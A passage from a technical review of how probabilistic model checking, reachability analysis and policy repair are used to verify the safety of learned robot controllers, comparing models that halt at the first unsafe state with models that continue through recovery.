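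If the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds the limit, a tool called COMICS produces a counterexample, a set of paths to unsafe states whose combined probability exceeds that limit. For example, the arm in the earlier table might have a limit of 0.08 on the probability of touching the obstacle within three steps. It first touches the obstacle at step one with probability 0.05, at step two with 0.035 and at step three with 0.0245. The first two paths add up to 0.085, so they form a counterexample, and the engineer can use them to trace the problem to the choice of move in the "reaching" state. Each path ends at its first touch. For a limit on damage, the paths would have to continue through recoveries and second touches, so they would be longer and there would be more of them.

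The researchers report that automated fixing was feasible and highly effective at limiting the probability of unsafe behaviour on this task. Two later studies covered more cases. *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015) considers a robot moved from a factory to a home, where its user can adjust it. It tests whether the probability of hitting a person is negligible, and whether repair still works if the user's adjustments cause the unsafe behaviour. Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2016), in *Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies*, compared COMICS with the model checkers MRMC and PRISM on navigation, manipulation and reaching tasks, using real and simulated robots.

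In the workshop paper, Pathak and colleagues do not discuss whether the hand-written layer could soften a collision, or whether a collision should count as a failure or a fault. The answers would not affect the result under a limit on collisions, because a reflex that pulled the arm back after each touch would leave the collision probability unchanged, however much damage it prevented.

The layer also takes work to design, and some tasks have no obvious short list of situations. The workshop paper suggests U-trees for these tasks. This method divides up the state space during learning, based on what the agent experiences. The resulting states are still discrete, so a model checker should be able to handle them.

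### Greedy repair

Changing a policy so that it meets a limit is harder than checking whether it does. One approach writes the risk as a formula in the adjustable probabilities and solves for the smallest change that meets the limit, but the formula becomes unmanageable for all but small models. In *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models* (2015), Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues make many small changes instead. They assume that the state to avoid is absorbing, and if it isn't, they replace its outgoing transitions with a self-loop, as in the halting model.

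In their example, an object and a robot trying to catch it move at random between two places. At each step, each of them stays or moves with probability 1/2. A catch at place 1 is safe, a catch at place 2 is dangerous, and either ends the run. If the object and the robot start in different places, the probability of a dangerous catch is 1/2, by symmetry.

Suppose the robot is at place 1 and the object at place 2. Each of the four possible next situations has probability 1/4. The repair makes the robot stay where it is with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. The two situations with the robot at place 1 (a safe catch, or the two still apart) now have probability 0.35 each, and the two with the robot at place 2 (still apart, or a dangerous catch) have 0.15 each. Using the old risks of the four situations, the new average is

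0.35 × 0 + 0.35 × 1/2 + 0.15 × 1/2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.40.

This is less than the old average of 0.50, so the change counts as a repair. Recalculating the whole chain gives a risk of 1/3 from this situation and 4/9 from the original start. The robot may change each of its two probabilities of staying by at most 0.4, so more steps can follow. The lowest risk it can reach is 0.1, by staying at place 1 with probability 0.9 and leaving place 2 with probability 0.9.

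On larger models, the algorithm finds the most probable path from the start to the bad state and searches it for a state whose probabilities it can shift towards less dangerous successors. It gives priority to states near the end of the path, because a later repair downstream might otherwise undo an earlier one. Pathak and colleagues prove that a repair step never raises the risk from any state, and that when no further step is possible, the risk is as low as it can be without adding or removing transitions.

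The method was tested on a simulated robot that has to cross a square grid without entering certain "fatal" states. The aim was to reduce the risk to 0.001 or less within 45 minutes.

| Grid | States | Risk before | Risk after | Repair rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 2,305 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 77 |
| 64 × 64 | 4,097 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 53 |
| 128 × 128 | 16,385 | 0.150 | 0.001 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 65,537 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 111 |
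| 512 × 512 | 262,145 | 0.168 | 0.101 (out of time) | 60 |
| 512 × 512, 20 repairs per round | 262,145 | 0.168 | 0 | 11 |
| 1024 × 1024, 100 repairs per round | 1,048,577 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 3 |

Model checking took most of the time, so making several repairs between checks was enough to solve the 512 × 512 case. With the same change, the run on the largest grid finished in time, but the remaining risk was 0.036, which is 36 times the limit.

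Stopping at unsafe states loses nothing if they are fatal, but if the agent can survive them, the same algorithm has two problems. First, it gives every unsafe state a risk of 1, so it would replace a move that has a 0.03 probability of touching the obstacle lightly with one that has a 0.02 probability of hitting it hard. Second, it never improves what the policy does after touching the obstacle, because it has removed the row that describes this. In the earlier comparison of two policies, a repair that turned Policy B into Policy A would cut the first-entry probability from 20% to 10% but more than quadruple the probability of damage.

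The danger shrinks as the repair brings the probability of entering a marked state closer to zero. Before repair, that probability is 15.9% on the smallest grid, so if some of the marked states were survivable, the probability of damage could be anything from 0 to 15.9%. After repair, it could be at most 0.1%, whatever happens in those states. A repair that reduces first entry from 20% to 10% would still allow a probability of damage as high as 10%.

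### Neural networks and continuous states

The grid robot's policy fits in a table. A neural network that balances a pendulum has to act at any angle and any speed, so no table can list all the states. Bacci and Parker define the quantity they want by a recursion. Let f(s, k) be the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps from state s:

- f(s, k) = 1 if s is a failure state;
- f(s, k) = 0 if s is not a failure state and k = 0;
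- f(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) · f(s′, k − 1) otherwise, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

For the arm, with "touching" as the failure state, this gives 0.05, 0.085 and 0.1095 for one, two and three steps, as before. Because the first case takes priority, the calculation never uses the touching row, which is the only row of the arm's table that differs between the halting and continuing models.

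The MOSAIC algorithm covers infinitely many starting states by grouping states into boxes, each defined by a range of values for every variable. It splits a box until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece, calculates a new box that contains every state the action could lead to, and repeats this up to the step limit. If a box overlaps the failure region, the algorithm treats the whole box as a failure and stops exploring from it. This gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, which the algorithm can tighten by splitting the starting boxes further.

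Bacci and Parker applied this to a pendulum and to a pole balanced on a moving cart, where each action had a 0.2 probability of running twice by mistake. They looked seven steps ahead. The pendulum model had about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting. The analysis took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and about 30 for the cart. The upper bound was zero in part of the pendulum's starting region and close to zero in large parts of the cart's. But seven steps is short compared with a training episode, which could last 1,000 steps, and a pendulum with a bound of zero may still fall at the eighth step.

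The pendulum is a good candidate for the halting model. Its motor is too weak to lift the pole back up from some angles, and training episodes end when the pole passes an angle from which it can't recover. If the engineer sets the failure boundary at that angle, the recovery probability is zero, so the continuing model would give the same result as the halting model.

Their later work, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same recursion for networks that choose actions at random. The network may choose an action with slightly different probabilities in different states within one box, so each transition has a range of probabilities, and the bound uses the worst values in each range. Suppose the arm picks the direct move with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of a touch in one step is then between 0.044 and 0.056, and the probability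 of still reaching is between 0.664 and 0.736. The worst combination of these ranges gives a bound of 12.6% on the probability of a touch within three steps. That combination can't occur, because the choices that make a touch most probable also make the arm finish sooner. The true worst case is 11.8%, so the policy meets a limit of 12%, but the bound is too high to prove it.

Bacci and Parker found that simple versions of their abstraction gave bounds too high to be useful, so they developed a way to split the boxes where the uncertainty was greatest. With this refinement they verified policies for several standard benchmarks. Loose bounds are a general problem. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) names over-approximation as the main challenge for methods that calculate sets of reachable states, because the sets may be too coarse to prove or disprove a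 property. A verification tool can therefore reject a policy that is safe even by the halting model's strict standard.

### Repairing the decision before the failure

A collision often results from a decision made several steps earlier. Suppose the arm is still slow at step 5, speeds up at step 6 and hits the obstacle at step 9. If no action after step 6 could have prevented the collision, a repair that changes only the action at step 8 will not prevent it either. In 2025, Jain and colleagues developed a method for finding decisions like the one at step 6, which they call faults. Cascioli and colleagues use this method in a repair procedure.

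The method first runs the policy many times, steering chance events towards bad outcomes, and collects the runs that end in a failed state. It then checks whether any policy could still have guaranteed safety from each state along those runs. The fault is the decision that can lead from a state where safety could still be guaranteed to one where it could not. Checking states in this way is hard in large problems. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* presents a faster algorithm that starts from the existing policy, tries to prove it safe and changes it as little as possible whenever it discovers an unsafe state. This is efficient because a safe policy similar to the original often exists.

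Cascioli and colleagues adjust the values in decision-tree policies by the smallest amount that makes the policy choose differently at every known fault, then search for new faults and repeat. In a task where one car follows another, the share of sampled starting states from which the policy could fail fell from 22.4% to zero, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 77.6% to 100%. In one version of an aircraft-logistics task, the procedure fixed 2,574 faults, and the share of unsafe starting states fell from 100% to zero. Two verification tools each proved three policies safe, including the one for this aircraft-logistics task, but in many cases verification ran out of time or memory.

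Making a policy safer sometimes made it less likely to reach its goal. In one version of a block-stacking task, only 1.3% of starting states were unsafe before the repair. The procedure removed these, but the repaired policy often went round in circles, and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 91.8% to about 37%. Whether the repair was worthwhile depends on how bad the failures were. The halting model does not represent severity, and the procedure treats every failure as something to eliminate.

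This method is also stricter than a probability limit, because a starting state counts as unsafe if there is any chance of failure. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of a meteorite strike while crossing a road, a risk that makes every policy that crosses the road unsafe by this standard. They assume that a safe policy exists, which is true for 12 of their 13 groups of tasks, and leave a version that permits some probability of failure to future work.

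In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) also look for earlier decisions, but their procedure, ReachECO, ends with a proof that covers every starting state in a region. It divides the state space into cells and assigns one action to each. It then calculates, step by step, boxes that contain every state the system could reach from the starting region. If a box touches the unsafe region, ReachECO looks for a different action that avoids it. If there is none, it goes back a step and tries again, checking one step further ahead. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver then looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs together.

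As it runs, ReachECO builds up a losing set, the states from which no available action can prevent an eventual failure. For example, a car closing on the one in front at 10 metres per second, and able to brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to match the other car's speed. If the gap is 9 metres, a collision is certain even though the cars haven't touched yet.

Kresse and colleagues tested five controllers for this kind of car-following. ReachECO repaired all five, with a proof that they never hit the car in front when started from about 96% of the positions and speeds from which a collision was still avoidable. In a smaller version of the task, repair took an average of 163 seconds without building up the losing set, 29 seconds when building it up, and 3 seconds when given the exact set from the start. The average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861. For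 comparison, they retrained the original controllers for another 200,000 steps with an existing method, but none of the resulting controllers was completely safe, even in tests.

In a docking task, ReachECO certified three controllers until the moment of docking. It changed 3,309 cells in the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in tests, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. In a third task, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but the calculation found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and then certified the car. Test runs had almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether the possible violation was a real but rare danger or a result of the over-large boxes. The 1,000 clean runs don't rule out a real danger, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to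 about 0.3%.

If a controller is proven never to enter an unsafe state, the probability of damage is the same whether the engineer's model halts at unsafe states or continues past them, as long as damage can occur only through an unsafe state. The modelling choice still affects whether a proof is possible. If the engineer marks every light touch as unsafe, there may be no controller that can do the task without entering a marked state. ReachECO then returns "unknown", even if a controller exists that touches things gently and never breaks them.

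### When halting is the better choice

A practical reason to halt the model at the first unsafe state is that the engineer doesn't have to model what happens after contact. The force of a collision depends on speed, angle and materials, and the robot's reaction adds uncertainty. A motion simulator that is accurate up to contact can be poor after it. If the engineer continues the model past contact, the result depends heavily on the recovery probability. Suppose the robot has a 10% probability of entering the unsafe state per attempt. The halting model gives 10% whatever the recovery probability, but in the continued model, raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the calculated probability of damage from 1.1% to 0.11%. A manufacturer that wants to pass a safety check could make that change in good faith on the basis of a few dozen gentle touches.

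Halting also gives irreversible harm its full weight. A run that enters an unsafe state counts as a failure whatever reward came before it, and recoveries in other runs do not reduce the count. But the engineer has to use the undiscounted probability of entering an unsafe state. Geibel and Wysotzki also define a discounted risk, which makes their algorithm more stable, but in their grid experiment with this version they used it only for learning and used the undiscounted probability to decide whether a policy met the limit.

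Against this, the halting model counts a brush and a crash alike, and for a robot that works among objects and people this is a serious objection. Most of its contacts may be harmless, in which case a first-entry probability of 10% could go with almost any level of real danger. The engineer can try to meet the objection by marking only hard contacts as unsafe. Then the run has to continue after a light contact, so she needs the missing row after all, at least for the light ones. (Dong and colleagues' graded risk levels take this further.)

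The choice therefore depends mostly on which states the engineer has marked as unsafe and how low she can get the probability of entering them. A pole that has fallen too far to recover, or a car that has hit the one in front, is a natural place to stop. For the distillation tank or the iCub's arm, the first-entry probability is an upper bound on the probability of damage, and often a loose one. If she can bring it down to 0.1%, the bound is probably good enough and she doesn't need to model contact. If it stays at 10% and further repair stops the robot from doing its job, she can't tell from the halting model whether the policy is acceptable.

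A low upper bound is only as reliable as the model behind it. The iCub learned in a simulator, and ReachECO's proofs assume that its equations of motion cover everything the real system can do. Kresse and colleagues worked with systems that have few variables, and they call scaling to larger ones the most important remaining challenge. A person may also push the arm into the obstacle, an event the model probably leaves out. The arm would then take actions that nobody has checked, because a proof that halts at the first unsafe state does not cover what the policy does from there. Repair does not target those actions either, so they stay as training left them. If training episodes also ended at the first touch, the policy has never practiced in unsafe states.

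## Formal verification that follows the robot through unsafe states

Dong and colleagues study a wheeled robot that has learned to drive past obstacles to a goal area, and they estimate the transitions that the halting model deletes. Their Markov chain is very small because it contains only levels of risk, not positions or speeds.

### A chain of risk levels

The robot is a Turtlebot3 Waffle Pi with a laser scanner that measures distances up to 3.15 metres. At each step, the policy reads the scanner and sets a forward speed and a turning speed. Dong and colleagues reduce each run to a sequence of their distance-based risk levels: N (negligible risk), the benign failures B1 (two to three metres from the nearest obstacle), B2 (one to two metres) and B3 (under one metre), and the catastrophic state C.

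To estimate the probabilities, they count transitions:

p̂ᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / Σⱼ nᵢⱼ,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of steps from level i to level j in all the sampled runs. Suppose 200 steps start in B3, of which 150 stay there, 48 lead back to B2 and two end in a crash. The B3 row then contains 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01.

A second chain, which has only two states and runs in parallel with the first, models the end of the mission. At each step the mission terminates with probability 1/l, where l is the average mission length in the test runs. Termination doesn't depend on where the robot is, so the model leaves out the robot's progress towards the goal.

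### Five properties

Dong and colleagues define five properties on this combined chain. Here, a mission is "complete" if it has terminated without a crash. While the mission is still in progress, the robot is "critical" if it is in B3 and "clear" if it is in N.

| Property | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Probability of completing the mission without a crash | P=? [ F complete ] |
| Robustness | Probability of completing it, among runs that become critical | P=? [ F (critical ∧ F complete) ] / P=? [ F critical ] |
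| Resilience | Total deviation from negligible risk in a successful mission | R{"deviation"}=? [ F complete ] |
| Detection | Steps until the robot is first critical | R{"step"}=? [ F critical ] |
| Recovery | Steps from first being critical to being clear again | R{"step"}=? [ F (critical ∧ F clear) ] minus the detection steps |

The deviation at each step is 0 in N and a fixed amount dᵢ in level Bᵢ. To score resilience from 0 to 1, they divide the total deviation by the worst possible total (the largest dᵢ multiplied by the average length of a successful mission) and subtract the result from 1. They score detection similarly, but divide by the mission length alone.

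In an invented mission of 20 steps, the robot spends its first two steps in N, passes through B1, B2, B3, B2 and B1, and then stays in N until the end. It is first critical after four steps and clear again three steps later. With deviations of 1, 2 and 3 for the three levels, the total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9. The worst possible total is 3 × 20 = 60, so the resilience score is 1 − 9/60 = 0.85. If the robot spends five more steps in B3 and five fewer in N, recovery takes eight steps instead of three, and resilience drops to 0.60. The safety, robustness and detection measures are the same for both runs, and in a model that halts at B3, both runs are the same failure.

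Robustness is the closest of the five to the recovery probability, but the two differ. A robot that is still half a metre from a wall when its mission ends counts as robust, because the formula doesn't require it to move away, but one that backs off safely and later crashes into a different obstacle counts against robustness. A longer mission leaves more time for a later crash, so robustness can fall even if the robot handles each critical situation as well as before.

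The detection score is odd in a different way, because it is higher the sooner the robot becomes critical. Dong and colleagues reason that the robot can quickly notice a situation that deteriorates quickly. That makes sense for a robot with faulty sensors, because a slow drift towards a wall gives little warning. But a policy that keeps the robot away from walls for most of the mission also gets a low score. The score is converted from the average time until the robot first becomes critical, and an engineer with a halting model would want that time to be as long as possible.

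Like the earlier query for touches before the goal, the three R formulas can give infinite values. Taken literally, they give an infinite total deviation for any policy that sometimes crashes and an infinite detection time for any policy that sometimes finishes without a critical moment. Dong and colleagues describe resilience as a property of successful missions, so it is sensible to read the formulas as averages over the runs that reach the target.

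### What halting removes

If the engineer instead ends every run as a failure at the first level above negligible risk, she has to stop the mission chain as well. If she makes only the risk levels absorbing, a robot frozen 2.5 metres from a wall eventually "completes" its mission without a crash, and the safety figure rises towards 100%. The table shows what is left of each property if she stops both chains, and what is left if she halts the run only at B3.

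| Property | Run halts at any level above N | Run halts only at B3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Becomes the probability of finishing without ever leaving N | Becomes the probability of finishing without a crash or a critical moment |
| Robustness | Zero or undefined | Zero |
| Resilience | Perfect score for every policy that ever finishes | Counts only deviations in B1 and B2 |
| Detection | Lost, apart from direct jumps from N to B3 | Unchanged |
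| Recovery | Undefined | Undefined |

The crash probability changes too. With the stricter halt, the only crashes left in the model are those that happen directly from N.

For this robot, the stricter halt would be almost useless as a test. In a corridor less than six metres wide, the robot is always within three metres of a wall, so every run would fail immediately. The graded levels describe situations that a working robot passes through all the time, and they are informative only if the robot can recover from them in the model.

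### What the experiments found

Dong and colleagues trained the policy with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous choices such as speed, in a simulated maze with obstacles. The reward depended on the distance to obstacles and on acceleration. A training episode ended when the robot crashed, reached the goal or got stuck for more than 1,000 steps. They also used a physical Turtlebot in a laboratory with fixed and moving objects. The disturbance in both the model and the tests was sensor noise.

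They first checked how many runs the chain needs by sampling up to 500. The values for safety, robustness, detection and resilience were stable, especially from 300 runs onwards, so they used 300 in the later experiments. They did not calculate confidence intervals, and a stable estimate can still be wrong about rare events. If none of 300 runs ends in a crash, the estimated crash probability stays at zero throughout, although a true rate of up to about 1% per run would be compatible with the data.

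Dong and colleagues then recalculated the properties over the first 300 training episodes. The values swung widely at first, while the network was changing quickly, and gradually settled. The researchers conclude that standard training does not improve these properties and that engineers need training objectives designed to do so. The conclusion comes from a single algorithm on one kind of task, but it fits the way such training works, because maximising reward does not favour shorter recoveries unless long ones reduce the reward.

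They also found conflicts between the properties, so engineers may have to make trade-offs in training. The definitions make at least one conflict likely, because keeping away from obstacles for as long as possible tends to raise resilience but lowers the detection score.

Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis at several noise levels to connect simulation with reality, so that an engineer who knows how noisy the sensors will be at a real site could judge whether the policy is likely to be dependable enough there. This covers only the differences between simulation and reality that behave like sensor noise. They mention wind, weather and ground surfaces as other disturbances. A slippery floor, for example, changes how the robot moves as well as what it measures.

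The experiments leave out recovery, the property most directly relevant to choosing between halting and continuing, because PRISM and Storm could not calculate a reward for a formula with one "eventually" inside another. The engineer can get around this by starting the chain in B3 and calculating the average number of steps to N among the runs that get there. This works because, in a Markov chain, what happens after B3 does not depend on how the robot reached it.

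### Direction and speed

A real robot's next move depends on how it reached its current state. Suppose that on every approach to an obstacle the robot goes from N through B1 and B2 to B3, and then back the same way. Its steps out of B1 are split evenly between N and B2, and its steps out of B2 between B1 and B3. A Markov chain built from these counts describes a robot that turns round at random. After entering B1 from N, the modelled robot reaches B3 before returning to N with probability 1/3, whereas the real robot always does.

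The average number of visits to B3 per approach is nevertheless correct. The random robot gets there in only a third of its approaches, but then makes three visits on average, so the overall average is one. If an engineer counts every transition in a set of complete runs, including the last, the resulting chain always reproduces the average number of visits per run in that sample. Resilience adds up deviations over visits, so merging different situations into one level should affect it little, but robustness, detection and recovery could all be badly wrong.

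The engineer can split each level into "approaching" and "moving away", which fixes this example but adds a few states. She may also need to include speed, since a robot creeping alongside a wall 0.9 metres away is in B3, while one driving at full speed towards a wall 2.1 metres away is only in B1. Each addition spreads the same runs over more rows, and the rows for dangerous situations already have the fewest observations.

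### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) had already dealt with the problem of zero counts. Their example is an underwater robot that searches for a panel of valves and turns them. They model it as a Markov chain with three layers. The top layer contains normal operation, the middle one contains unsafe states such as low visibility in muddy water, and the bottom one contains failures, some of them catastrophic. From an unsafe state, the robot can return to normal operation or fail. The top layer comes from the robot's policy, and engineers work out the other two with conventional safety analysis, in which experts list how components can fail and what would follow.

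The method treats common transitions and catastrophic ones differently. For a common transition, an expert gives a prior estimate p₀ and a weight n₀, the number of imaginary observations that the estimate is worth. The updated estimate is

(n₀p₀ + nᵢⱼ) / (n₀ + nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of observed steps out of state i. Experts rarely know p₀ or n₀ exactly, so they give ranges. For the probability of finding the valves in one step at the first of two search speeds, the ranges were 0.01 to 0.1 for p₀ and 100 to 300 for n₀. In 49 earlier missions, the robot succeeded in 85 of 1,566 such steps. The lower bound is therefore (300 × 0.01 + 85)/1,866 = 0.047, and the upper bound is (300 × 0.1 + 85)/1,866 = 0.062. If the observed frequency falls outside the expert's range, the method gives one of the bounds a smaller weight, so the interval widens and shows that the expert's estimate and the data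 disagree.

Catastrophic failures need a different method because engineers normally redesign a robot after one, which makes the old data obsolete. The data for the current design therefore contain no catastrophic failures, and simple counting would give a probability of zero. Zhao and colleagues ask the expert only for θ, the confidence that a catastrophic failure from the unsafe state is impossible. Many prior distributions are compatible with θ, and they use the one that gives the highest expected failure probability. After n steps out of the unsafe state without a catastrophe, that probability x satisfies

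E(x) ≤ (1 − θ)/(θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ,

which is about 0.37(1 − θ)/(θn) when n is large. With θ = 0.9, their estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per step. The true value was 10⁻⁵, so the method erred on the side of caution, by a factor of about three. But the result also depends on the expert. If the expert had been 50% confident instead of 90%, the bound would have been nine times as high for the same data.

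From these estimates, Zhao and colleagues calculated that the next mission had an 85.7% to 96.1% probability of success and a 0.08% to 0.16% probability of catastrophe. They could compare estimates with true values only because they simulated the missions in PRISM, with probabilities based on information from a real project, PANDORA. The results show that the estimators work when the structure of the chain is correct, but not how often a real robot gets out of muddy water.

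The robot can also update the chain during a mission and recalculate its prospects from its current state. If the probability of catastrophe gets too high, it can abort or restart with a different policy. A halting model can't guide this decision, because it counts the mission as a failure once the robot is in muddy water and gives no basis for choosing between actions after that. The widening intervals are another warning. If a sensor fails to detect the mud, the robot keeps searching at normal speed and never finds the valves, and several estimates start to conflict with the data at once.

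### A later assessment that halts

Three of the same researchers later chose to halt. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, assess a BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle that has learned to dock in a cage. Starting from a small region of possible positions, they calculate a region that contains every position the vehicle could reach at each step, allowing for sensor error. If that region touches the cage, the whole starting region counts as unsafe. They then weight each starting region Cᵢ by G(Cᵢ), the probability that the vehicle starts there:

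probability of failure = Σ G(Cᵢ) × (1 − Pr(safe from Cᵢ)).

Nothing in this calculation follows the vehicle past a violation. The paper's justification is that, in safety-critical applications, any failure could have unsafe consequences.

In a test with 500 starting states, the method gave more pessimistic results than random sampling, partly because errors build up along the path. In some cases the calculated region grew quickly and reached the cage, even though the vehicle was not at the region's edge. With the original version of the software, almost every start looked unsafe. The improved version gave tighter regions and took an average of 6.7 seconds instead of 128.5. Continuing past contact would give the regions more steps to grow, so the halting model suits this kind of proof, as it did Bacci and Parker's boxes.

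### Recovery before the violation

Several papers verify recovery, but usually for a system that has not yet entered an unsafe state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a state is recoverable if a backup policy can, with high probability, return the system within a set number of steps to a region where it can remain safe. All the recoverable states lie inside the safe set. Similarly, in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned policy steers the system back to a certified region and must keep it in the safe set on the way. *RECREG* (2026) combines recovery with model checking. It estimates transition probabilities from data, calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and uses the result to decide which actions to allow.

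*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) adds a time limit by proving that a learned policy either reaches its goal or hands control to a recovery controller within a finite number of steps. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes checks for learned safety certificates, which are functions that mark out where a system should be safe. These checks test whether the system stays outside the failure set for a given period, but not whether it returns after entering that set.

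Whether these methods count as halting or continuing depends on which states the engineer marks as unsafe. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026), a vehicle running a red light forces a car out of the region where the car's policy guarantees safety. The method adjusts the policy's outputs only until the car is back in that region. If the engineer marks everything outside the region as unsafe, this is a continuing model with a collision as the damage state. If she marks only collisions as unsafe, the whole manoeuvre happens before the first unsafe state, so the halting model can represent it.

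The same is true of the Turtlebot, whose benign failures are defined by distance and whose runs end in the event of a crash. The underwater robot's low visibility doesn't involve contact either. These models include unsafe states, but none gives the probability that an arm that has touched an obstacle will draw back without breaking anything. An engineer who has marked contact as unsafe can reuse their properties and estimators, but she has to collect the contact data herself.

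### How much data recovery needs

Verification that continues after the robot enters an unsafe state distinguishes near misses from crashes, but the numbers used to do this come from rare events. How serious this objection is depends on how low the damage limit is.

Suppose a policy enters an unsafe state in 10% of attempts and returns to its start after each recovery, and at most 2% of its runs may end in damage. The earlier formula for damage then gives a required recovery probability of at least 81.6%. Fifteen independent entries without damage are enough to show this with 95% confidence. If the limit is 0.1%, the required probability rises to 99.1%, and the engineer needs about 330 entries without damage. Those entries would take about 3,300 attempts, slightly more than the 3,000 undamaged runs that would establish the same limit directly, without a Markov chain.

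She can avoid most of those attempts by starting each test in the unsafe state, so that every test counts as an entry. The staged entries have to resemble the real ones, because a robot placed beside a wall will recover more often than one that arrives at speed. A policy trained only on episodes that ended at the first violation may also recover badly, and these tests would show that before anyone relied on an optimistic estimate.

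The objection that engineers set the risk levels by judgement is harder to answer with more data. If Dong and colleagues moved the boundary of B3 from one metre to half a metre, the scores for robustness, detection and recovery would all change, although the robot would behave as before and crash just as often. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing policies under the same boundaries. A limit such as "robustness of at least 0.95" means little until the engineer has shown that crashes become more likely from the distance her B3 marks.

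## Simulation experiments that end or continue an episode after a violation

A simulator, like a Markov chain, needs a rule for what happens after a violation. In Dong and colleagues' simulator, a training episode ended when the Turtlebot crashed but continued after a near miss. Researchers set this rule before training, so it can change both the policy and the safety figures they later report.

### Environments that count violations and environments that stop

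In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for research on safe learning, a violation adds a cost and the episode continues. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its three robots: a point that moves on a plane, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. The robots move to goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. By default, the cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for every other step, and the environment reports these costs separately from the reward.

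Ray and colleagues add up the costs over each episode and require the average total to stay within a limit, which makes each task a constrained Markov decision process. They keep cost and reward separate because a fixed penalty is hard to choose. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. In their tests, an algorithm that adjusted the penalty during training exceeded the cost limit by 2.6% of the amount by which the same algorithm exceeded it without a penalty, but earned 24% as much reward.

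*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this benchmark with more robots, tasks for several agents and tasks that rely on camera images. Violations, such as touching a pillar, displacing a vase or entering a dangerous area, still add costs.

Walking tasks usually end the episode after a violation. In *Humanoid*, a task from the widely used simulation library Gymnasium, a two-legged robot has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the height of the robot's torso leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0. Setting the option terminate_when_unhealthy to False (the default is True) turns off the height rule. The episode then continues after a fall, but while the robot is on the ground it doesn't get the bonus of 5 given for each step at a healthy height. Earlier versions had a bug that could give the bonus to an unhealthy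 robot, although with the height rule on, this could add at most one extra bonus per fall.

Whether a fall ends the episode depends on the task, not on the simulated body. In Gymnasium's *Humanoid Standup*, a similar robot starts on the ground, in a posture that ends the other task, and has to get up. The rule can also vary between versions of the same task. According to a comment in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, early termination applies only to the standard version of its humanoid task, not the hard one.

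Reaching the step limit ends an episode without a violation. The mujocolab documentation lists tilting too far and sinking too low as reasons for termination, but classifies a time-out as a truncation. After a termination, the learning algorithm sets all future reward to zero, whereas after a truncation it can still estimate the reward the robot would have received.

### Training that ends at the first violation

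Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turned early termination into a general method for learning under a cost limit. They modify the task to keep a running total of costs. When the total exceeds the limit, the agent moves to an absorbing state and receives a final reward, rₑ. They prove that in a deterministic environment, if rₑ is low enough, the best policy for the modified task is also the best policy for the original task that stays within the limit.

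Sun and colleagues argue for stopping because an ideal policy never breaks the constraints, so the agent doesn't need to learn what to do afterwards. They show that in a task with S states, U of them unsafe, ending the episode at a violation can reduce the worst-case loss of reward during learning by a factor of at least S/(S − U + 1). With 100 states, 40 of them unsafe, the factor is 100/61, or about 1.6. The proof assumes that the agent can never leave the unsafe states, so it does not cover tasks in which recovery is possible.

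In one experiment, an agent had 32 steps to cross a maze without stepping into lava. The new method succeeded in all 10 trials on an easy level and in 8 of 10 on a hard one. None of the three other algorithms succeeded in more than 4 trials on the easy level or 2 on the hard one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of termination, because the new method also includes a network that summarises the agent's last few steps.

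Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test on three walking tasks, including Humanoid. They trained two algorithms, one with the extra network and one without, and ran each with termination on and with it off. Both algorithms learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode. A likely reason is that an untrained robot falls almost at once and would otherwise spend most of each episode on the ground, where it learns little about walking.

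They also ended each training episode at the first cost in two Safety Gym tasks that normally allow some violations, with limits of 25 and 50 on the total cost per episode. Their method reached higher reward and lower cost than the alternatives. In the car task, it also did better than a version that tracked how much of the cost limit was left. Training with the halting model can therefore produce a good policy for a continuing task, at least when the agent can do the task without violations.

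### Termination that depends on severity

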